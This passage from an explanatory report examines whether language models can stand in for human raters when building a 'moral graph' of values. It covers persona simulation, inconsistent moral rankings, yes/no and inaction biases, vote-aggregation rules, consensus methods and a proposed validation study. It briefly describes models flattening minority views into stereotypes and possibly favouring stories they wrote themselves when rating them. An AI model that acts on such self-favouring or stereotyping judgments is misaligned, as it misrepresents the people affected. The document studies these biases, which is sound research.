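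Where people were almost evenly split, the gap for the GPT models grew to about 34 points, because even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. The models also mentioned a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their top ten values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

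This is a serious problem for finding minority insight. In the earlier example of the surprisingly popular method, curiosity won because 40% of raters chose it, more than the 22% the crowd had predicted. A simulated crowd that picks discipline every time would give curiosity no votes, and no method of counting could recover that answer.

Giving each simulated rater a persona, such as a 60-year-old woman, doesn't solve the problem. In Russo and colleagues' study, simulated raters with personas did slightly worse than the GPT models without them. Wu and Dreher found that a 16-year difference in a persona's age changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points out of six. Much richer profiles don't solve the problem either. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a review, cites 19 studies that built a "digital twin" of each participant from detailed personal data. The twins' answers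 had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they copied, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between individuals.

A model given a persona can also replace a missing minority's views with a stereotype. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. Its answers for this group and for non-binary people were often more like outsiders' imitations than like what group members wrote.

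Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, but their explanation could apply to later ones. Text that mentions an identity often comes from people outside that group, and training on likely text rewards the most common answer instead of the full range of answers. Models can misrepresent countries in the same way. According to UMass Amherst (2026), researchers there found that models portray less Western nations as less morally concerned than they are. The global moral graph that the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed in 2023 would be expensive to build with human raters. Its builders would be strongly tempted to simulate those raters, even though they are the ones a model may misrepresent.

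Replacing people with language models could lose details like those given by the woman who contributed Religious Adherence. A model told to answer as a devout Christian might well have supplied her opening slogan, but it would have been less likely to produce her change of mind since college or her refusal to help people follow other religions.

Russo and colleagues had more success when they told models which values people tend to mention on each topic. This improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%, but it required collecting people's reasons first. A moral graph project could similarly keep its human interviews and simulate only some of the votes.

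Even perfect predictions of human ratings wouldn't justify replacing people altogether. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so those affected must be able to correct a model's account of them and contest how much weight that account gets.

### Do models have a moral ranking of their own?

If a developer wants a model's own view of which values are wiser, the model's choices should at least fit some ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* between January and April 2026, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model compared violations of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, and judged which violation was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. The researchers repeated this at six levels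 of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices formed a ranking without cycles. Coin tosses would do this only about once in 400 sets, so the models weren't choosing at random. But only 8 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, passed a stricter test in which the model had to follow its ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair.

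The rankings also depended on which option came first. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order changed the ranking or determined whether there was one. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care moved from worst to second least bad. A model that always picked the first option could pass the test for cycles if the researchers listed the principles in a consistent order, but reversing the list would reverse its ranking.

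Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. The invented figures below show how an average can create a ranking that no set contains.

| Comparison | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity over discipline | 90% | 40% | 65% |
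| Discipline over harmony | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Curiosity over harmony | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Each set contains a cycle, but the averages rank curiosity first, discipline second and harmony third. A developer who saw only the last column would think the model ranks the three values consistently.

Wasson and colleagues measured the probability of each answer before the model wrote anything, so they had to switch off the models' reasoning and leave out Claude, which doesn't provide those probabilities. Models that reason first might be more consistent. The vignettes also weren't perfectly matched for severity, so the rankings may partly reflect how bad each example was rather than how much weight the model gave the principle.

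### Models that prefer to say no

Human raters tend to say yes too often, but some models say no too often. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas in two preregistered studies, with 474 and 491 people. The first study tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Most models leaned towards "no", so their advice flipped when the researchers reworded the question, while people showed no such bias.

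Suppose 30% of a model's answers are an automatic no, and 70% of the rest favour a move from discipline to curiosity. The move gets 49% and falls short of a majority. Asking about the reverse move shows the effect of the automatic noes. If the other 30% of the non-automatic answers favour discipline, the reverse move gets 21%, so curiosity still leads by 28 points. Simulated raters therefore need reversed transitions as much as people do.

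Cheung and colleagues also found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This could affect which values models favour. For example, a model might choose curiosity over routine partly because the parent has to do less to encourage curiosity than to enforce a routine. Both biases probably came from training models to be chatbots, since neither appeared in a version of Llama without that training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

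But reversing the question doesn't reveal every bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. He asked whether they approved or opposed the same course of action, varied which answer came first, and in some trials replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This let him distinguish a preference for a word or position from a tendency to endorse whatever the question proposed.

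On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91, nearly all from the word "no" and the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards endorsing the proposal by 0.42. A tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have hidden this leaning in the ordinary questions. Reasoning reduced the leaning to 0.22. The biases showed most in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, which in a moral graph would be the close edges.

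Asking models to answer in their own words worked better. The models made a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 free-text replies, and two other models classifying the replies agreed 99.3% of the time. The results also fitted well with ratings on a numerical scale. A moral graph project could show a model the two opposite stories, ask it to write which parent, if either, became wiser, and have a different model record the verdict.

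### Combining votes from several models

In Russo and colleagues' study, a panel of models came closer to the human shares than any single model did, but it was still off by 22 points on average. The surprisingly popular method is meant to recover answers that the majority misses. For panels of models, however, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, under their assumptions, the method does worse than a majority vote, while an inverted version does better than one.

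They calculate predicted shares from how often each pair of models has agreed across a large set of questions, rather than asking the models to predict one another's answers. They shuffle the answer labels so that A is correct no more often than B. They also assume that each model does at least as well as guessing, and that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. In their proof, the correct answer's average advantage is largest under the inverted rule and smallest under the surprisingly popular rule.

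Their example has four models, two that are always right and two that guess. Suppose both guessers pick the wrong answer, so the vote is tied at 50%. The two reliable models have always agreed in the past, so each one's vote predicts the other's, which raises the predicted share for the correct answer to 58%. This is higher than its actual share, so the surprisingly popular rule rejects it. The inverted rule calculates the predictions as if every model had given the opposite answer. This lowers the predicted share to 42%, below the actual share, so the correct answer wins. Over all possible votes, the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, and the inverted rule is always right.

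The original method works on the Philadelphia question because people who know the capital also know that others will get this question wrong. Ai and colleagues' predictions contain only general rates of agreement, and the shuffling removes any shared leaning towards one label. The surprisingly popular rule then has no common misconception to correct, and it penalises answers because reliable models agree on them. Ai and colleagues add that capable models have fewer of the shared biases that the rule relies on in people. Their result doesn't show what would happen if each model predicted the others' answers to the specific question.

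Ai and colleagues simulated four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. On two-option questions, the surprisingly popular rule was right 80% of the time, a majority vote 85% and the inverted rule 90%. They then tested GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on real questions. The models chose the better of two chatbot replies, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and predicted which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. The inverted rule beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. All these questions had reference answers, but a moral graph has none.

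### Copies and close relatives

The inverted rule treats agreement as a sign of reliability, which can mislead when models agree because they are related. Suppose the example instead had two copies of one model that guesses and two independent models that are each right 80% of the time. The copies choose discipline and the independent models choose curiosity. Curiosity has a 94% chance of being correct, because the independent models are rarely both wrong. But the copies have always agreed with each other, so the inverted rule treats them as the more reliable pair and chooses discipline.

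Related models usually differ a little in practice. When Ai and colleagues combined eight models, two from each of four families, the inverted rule still beat a majority vote by 0.4 to 1 point. But two models can be so similar that counting both as raters would mostly count one opinion twice. In Schröder and colleagues' study, Centaur's ratings correlated at 1.00 with those of the Llama model it was built from, and at 0.92 after the rewording, even though Centaur had received further training on about 10 million human responses.

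Asking one model the same question a thousand times shows how much its answers vary, but not whether its usual answer is right. If the errors of any two simulated raters have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand of them provide only about as much information as two independent raters. A majority of 900 to 100 could therefore be weaker evidence for an edge than agreement among a dozen people who reached their views separately.

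A model used as a rater may also have written the stories it rates. If GPT-4 had judged the stories it wrote for the 2024 trial, it would have been assessing its own reasoning, and whatever led it to produce that reasoning might also have led it to rate it as convincing.

Researchers can measure this bias by having two models each write stories about the same moves and judge both sets. Suppose the first model approves 80% of its own stories and 60% of the second's, while the second approves 75% of its own and 65% of the first's. On average, the models approve 77.5% of their own stories and 62.5% of each other's, a difference of 15 points. The two models should come from different families, because models from the same family might favour each other's reasoning almost as much as their own, which would make the bias look smaller than it is.

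## Checking the ratings without an answer key

Controls for yes-saying, vivid writing and other influences can show that something besides wisdom affected a vote, but not that what remains is wisdom. To show that, researchers need to know whether the votes are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. They can't check this against an answer key, as Prelec and colleagues could with state capitals, because there is no reference for whether curiosity is wiser than discipline.

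### What a valid vote would match

What counts as a valid vote depends on what makes one value wiser than another, if anything does.

Some philosophers think that moral truths don't depend on what anybody believes. Their best argument is that whole societies can be mistaken. Slavery was wrong even when most people with any power accepted it, and abolitionists recognized this rather than making it true. On this view, a vote is valid if raters cast it because the value really is wiser. A survey can't measure that directly, but how raters reach their answers can provide evidence. Agreement between people with very different upbringings would make validity more likely, and it would be less likely if answers changed with how the values were written. A vote isn't valid just because the rater stands by it after a month of reflection, since people can reflect all their lives and still be wrong.

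Others think that a value is wiser for someone if she would endorse it after learning the facts, hearing the objections and trying to live by it. They argue that a supposed truth about how she should live would give her no reason to follow it if no amount of reflection could lead her to accept it. Klingefjord and colleagues' definition is close to this view, since it counts a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to live by it no longer needs the old one. The definition also provides a rough answer key. A parent who votes for curiosity could try it for a school term and then say whether she still needs discipline. Her vote was valid if it predicted her answer, so the main checks are to ask voters again, show them counter-arguments and have them try the value.

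A third group denies that moral claims are true or false. They think calling curiosity wiser expresses admiration for it or recommends it, rather than reporting a fact. This view explains how two parents can agree completely about how discipline and curiosity affect a child and still disagree about which is better. It also doesn't have to explain how anyone could detect a moral fact. If they are right, votes can be valid only as a record of people's attitudes, so the relevant checks are whether raters answered honestly, whether their answers are stable, and whether the sample includes the people affected.

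All three views give researchers reason to distrust votes swayed by the quality of a story or a habit of saying yes. The views differ most when a majority and a minority disagree and both pass every check. If both sides are judging the same situation, only the first view implies that one of them must be mistaken.

### Scoring raters by how much they agree

Some statistical methods estimate how reliable each rater is from the votes alone. Anthropologists developed one of them, cultural consensus theory, because they often ask questions whose answers they don't know, such as which diseases people in a town consider contagious. People who know a subject should give the same answers, while people who don't will guess and often disagree.

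The basic theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everybody, that people answer independently of one another, and that each person is equally competent on every question. A person's competence, D, is the probability that she knows an answer instead of guessing. For yes-or-no questions, any two raters should then satisfy this equation:

2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = D of the first × D of the second

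Three or more raters provide enough pairs to estimate each rater's competence. The method then infers the correct answers, giving more weight to more competent raters.

In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions. The competence scores correlated at 0.93 with scores based on the real answers, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It got one wrong because most of the students believed a false statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton.

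Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed another method, designed for errors in patients' records. For a yes-or-no question, it estimates how often each rater says yes when the true answer is yes and when it is no. The method starts with provisional answers, estimates each rater's error rates from them, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the results settle. Someone who says yes to everything has the same rate in both cases, so the method gives her votes no weight. In the basic version of consensus theory, two such people would look perfectly competent because they always agree. Romney and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem.

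The 2024 trial's votes are too sparse for consensus theory. If its stories had been spread evenly over 100 edges, two raters who each judged three stories would have had less than a one in ten chance of judging any of the same ones.

### How a correct minority gets a low score

More votes would not fix a deeper flaw. Suppose five people judge a large number of stories for which an answer key exists. Four of them tend to approve well-written stories. The fifth, Grace, always recognises a real gain in wisdom. Approving the well-written stories and rejecting the rest gives the correct answer for 70% of the stories, and the four judge this way 90% of the time.

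Any two of the four agree on 82% of the stories (0.9² + 0.1²). Since 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, each gets a competence score of 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Each agrees with Grace on 66% of the stories (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Since 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32, Grace's score is 0.32/0.8, or 0.4.

| Rater | Correct answers | Real competence | Estimated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 66% | 0.32 | 0.8 |
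| Grace | 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The method scores Grace half as high as the people she should be correcting. When inferring the answers, it counts her vote about two fifths as much as each of theirs, and it gets about 95% of the stories with misleading writing wrong. Dropping her as unreliable would raise the average agreement between raters from 76% to 82%, so the data would seem to have improved. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises this practice and argues that projects often reach high agreement by removing dissenting raters or their answers.

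Checking whether the theory fits the votes wouldn't reveal the mistake, because these scores fit every pair's agreement exactly. Dawid and Skene's model has the same weakness. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the model assumes raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Here the four raters share a bias, but their votes are independent once the quality of the writing is fixed, so the model would mistake good writing for the true answer.

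Language models provide a real example of agreement from a shared source. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), each of 20 countries had a panel of four personas, all played by a single language model, that answered 310 moral dilemmas. A standard test compares the strongest pattern of agreement with the next strongest, and takes a ratio above 3 as evidence of one shared culture. All 20 panels passed, with a median ratio above 22.

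A second rater like Grace would make the problem easier to notice. The two would agree on every story, while scores of 0.4 imply that they should agree on only 58%. Some methods are designed to find such groups. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) uses a version of consensus theory that allows several sets of correct answers, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test of whether raters seem to share one truth or differ systematically.

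Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, split 80% to 20% into two groups that sincerely disagreed about some of 500 items. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods recovered the larger group's answers well, but missed more of the smaller group's answers as disagreement grew. A new method that estimates separate answers for each group recovered most of both. It requires knowing each rater's group, though, and having enough raters from each group. When the smaller group made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy for that group. At 10%, the method would have needed more than 15 ratings per item.

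Finding two groups still doesn't show which is right. The votes would fit Dawid and Skene's model equally well if the labels "wiser" and "not wiser" were swapped and every reliable rater became an unreliable one. Researchers usually rule this out by assuming that most raters do better than chance. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), for example, explicitly assumes that people label more than half of the texts correctly. That is reasonable for sorting texts, but on moral questions, whether most people judge correctly is much of what researchers are trying to establish. In 1942, for example, most white Americans would have given the wrong answer on whether Black and white children should attend the same schools.

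These methods can perform poorly even when a correct answer exists. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested a model, related to Dawid and Skene's, that combines several doctors' outlines of the same organ or tumour. In simulations where the target filled 5% of the image, the model scored 0.28 for overlap with the true outline, compared with 0.84 for a majority vote. The paper recommends majority voting for up to ten raters and warns that people trained at the same institution may share biases that make the model overconfident.

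### Indirect checks

Researchers can also compare the votes with a different kind of evidence. These comparisons cannot prove that raters recognised wisdom, but each could refute a particular claim about the raters.

One check is to compare raters with people who should know more. Romney and colleagues cite a study in which healers and older women agreed more about diseases than other women did, as one would expect if agreement reflected knowledge. For the homework scenario, the comparison group could be parents who have got a child through a long spell of refusing to work. If 70% of all raters approve the move to curiosity but only 40% of these parents do, the majority has probably missed something that experience teaches. Equal approval would be harder to interpret, because the experience might be irrelevant or everyone might recognise the wiser value from its card, as the trial's designers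 hoped. Researchers should choose the group before they see any votes, so that they don't select people as experts for agreeing with them. The rise of Informed Autonomy in the 2024 trial is evidence of this kind, but it concerns only one card.

Researchers could also check whether different methods give the same answer. They could compare votes on stories, forced choices, the conclusions of discussion groups, and what parents say after trying a value at home. If the methods disagree, they can't all be measuring wisdom. But they could also agree because they share a bias, especially if GPT-4 wrote the material for all of them.

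The Moral Machine, an online platform about self-driving cars, asked visitors whom a car should spare when its brakes fail, and collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article by the platform's creators in Behavioral Scientist, compares the results with the report of a German expert commission. The public and the experts would both sacrifice animals to save people, but the public largely approved of sparing children at the expense of the elderly, while the experts rejected any discrimination by age. If there is a right answer, at least one side is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

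Researchers can also check whether votes depend on features unrelated to wisdom, such as a story's length or its position in the session. If longer stories won much more approval regardless of the direction of the move, raters would not be responding only to the values. Researchers should choose these features carefully, since the length of a values card, for example, might be a fair reason for a vote. A longer card may describe a more comprehensive value.

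Finally, some moral disagreements depend on facts that researchers can check. Someone may prefer discipline because she thinks children who follow their curiosity rarely finish their homework. Researchers could ask raters several factual questions like this that good studies have settled. If 70% of all raters approve the move to curiosity but only 45% of the best informed do, the majority's approval may depend on a factual mistake. To test this, researchers could tell a random half of the raters the facts and see whether their votes change.

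Questions with known answers could also help Dawid and Skene's model tell reliable raters from unreliable ones. But this works only if people who know the facts are also better judges of the values. Romney and colleagues point out that someone who knows a lot about sailing may know little about tennis.

### Evidence or verdict

Some critics would object to the whole exercise even if the votes did well on these checks. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) criticises Delphi, a language model trained on crowd workers' moral judgments to give verdicts such as "It's wrong" on short descriptions of situations.

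A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate, but Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way. Anyone can verify an ox's weight, but moral questions have no such answer. Averages also tend to reflect the status quo. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those prejudices. A survey can report that people disagree, but a system that gives verdicts has to treat some of their judgments as correct.

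Talat and colleagues also object on political grounds. Societies revise their moral views through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery, but a model trained on today's judgments relies on majority opinion without letting anyone argue back. They call this "populism without democracy". Nobody is clearly responsible for the model's verdicts either, since no single crowd worker holds the combined view.

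The charge of a category error is the weakest part of this argument. A question can have an answer that nobody can check by measurement, and people who believe in independent moral truths think moral questions have such answers. The example of the Roma shows that majorities can be badly wrong, but fallible people's judgments can still be evidence. The political objection doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. It applies somewhat less to a moral graph than to Delphi, because people can inspect and dispute individual arrows, but only if the graph's owner publishes it and has to respond to disputes.

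The Moral Machine's creators defend crowd judgments as evidence for decision-makers, but say nobody should translate them directly into policy. Experts may overrule the public, but they should know when they do so and be ready to explain why. Public opinion can also help when experts can't agree. The German commission, for example, recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting one victim against another. Behavioral Scientist suggests that policymakers could use citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker.

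This defence is not enough for a moral graph. The Moral Machine's results are evidence of what its visitors prefer, but a moral graph is supposed to show which values are wiser, and that claim has to pass the indirect checks. The votes also become verdicts in practice if a company trains a chatbot on the winning values without anyone reviewing them first. To use the votes as evidence, the company would need a named person who can reject an arrow, must give reasons, and is accountable to the people affected.

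### A combined study

The study proposed here could test most of the rival explanations together, though its thresholds are matters of judgment. Researchers would take 60 edges from the 2024 graph and write a plain and a vivid story for each direction. Each story would carry a label saying that the new value is common, a label saying that it is rare, or no label. With 12 versions of each pair and ten votes per version, the study would need 7,200 votes, or 1,200 people judging six stories each. Raters would state their own values beforehand, and nobody would see the same pair twice.

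The analysis would estimate how much each influence adds to the log-odds of a "wiser" vote, where zero means a 50% chance:

log-odds = y + (w × direction) + (b × ownership) + (c × popularity) + (q × quality)

| Part of the model | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | How readily this rater says yes |
| w | How strongly raters favour one value in this pair over the other |
| Direction | +1 for a move along the 2024 arrow, −1 for the reverse |
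| Ownership | +1 for a move toward the rater's own value, −1 for a move away, 0 if she holds neither |
| Popularity | +1 if the label calls the new value common, −1 if rare, 0 without a label |
| Quality | 1 for a vivid story, 0 for a plain one |

Suppose y is 0.4, w is 0.5, b is 0.3, c is 0.1 and q is 0.6. A rater who holds discipline reads a vivid story about moving to curiosity, with curiosity labelled common. Her log-odds of approving it are 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.3, which is a 79% chance. For an equally vivid story about moving to discipline, with discipline labelled common, her log-odds are 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9, or 71%, so she would probably approve either story.

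The researchers would publish in advance which results would count against the claim that raters recognise wisdom.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| On average, moves along the 2024 arrows win by less than 5 percentage points over the reverse moves | Raters in 2024 mostly approved whatever direction they saw |
| b is larger than w | Each side prefers its own value, so the arrow depends on who is in the sample |
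| c is larger than w | Calling the old value common and the new one rare reverses the arrow |
| q is more than twice w | A vivid story for the reverse move beats a plain story for the arrow |
| At least half the lead disappears when raters answer again a month later, after reading the best case for the other value | The votes were not considered judgments |
| The lead disappears among experienced or well-informed raters | The majority lacks relevant knowledge |

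A large y would not count against the claim, because it adds the same amount in both directions.

The study could estimate the average lead across all 60 pairs to within about 3 points, but the lead for a single pair only to within about 18. It could therefore test the method much better than it could settle individual arrows.

Even if none of these results appeared, w would still include any bias that all the raters shared. Americans may simply like stories in which people follow their interests, and the model would count that taste as support for curiosity, as it would have counted good writing in Grace's group. Researchers could repeat the study in a country where parents and schools emphasize discipline more. If the arrow reversed there, someone who ties wisdom to reflective endorsement could accept both results, but someone who believes in independent moral truths would have to find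 a relevant difference between the countries or conclude that one group of parents is mistaken.
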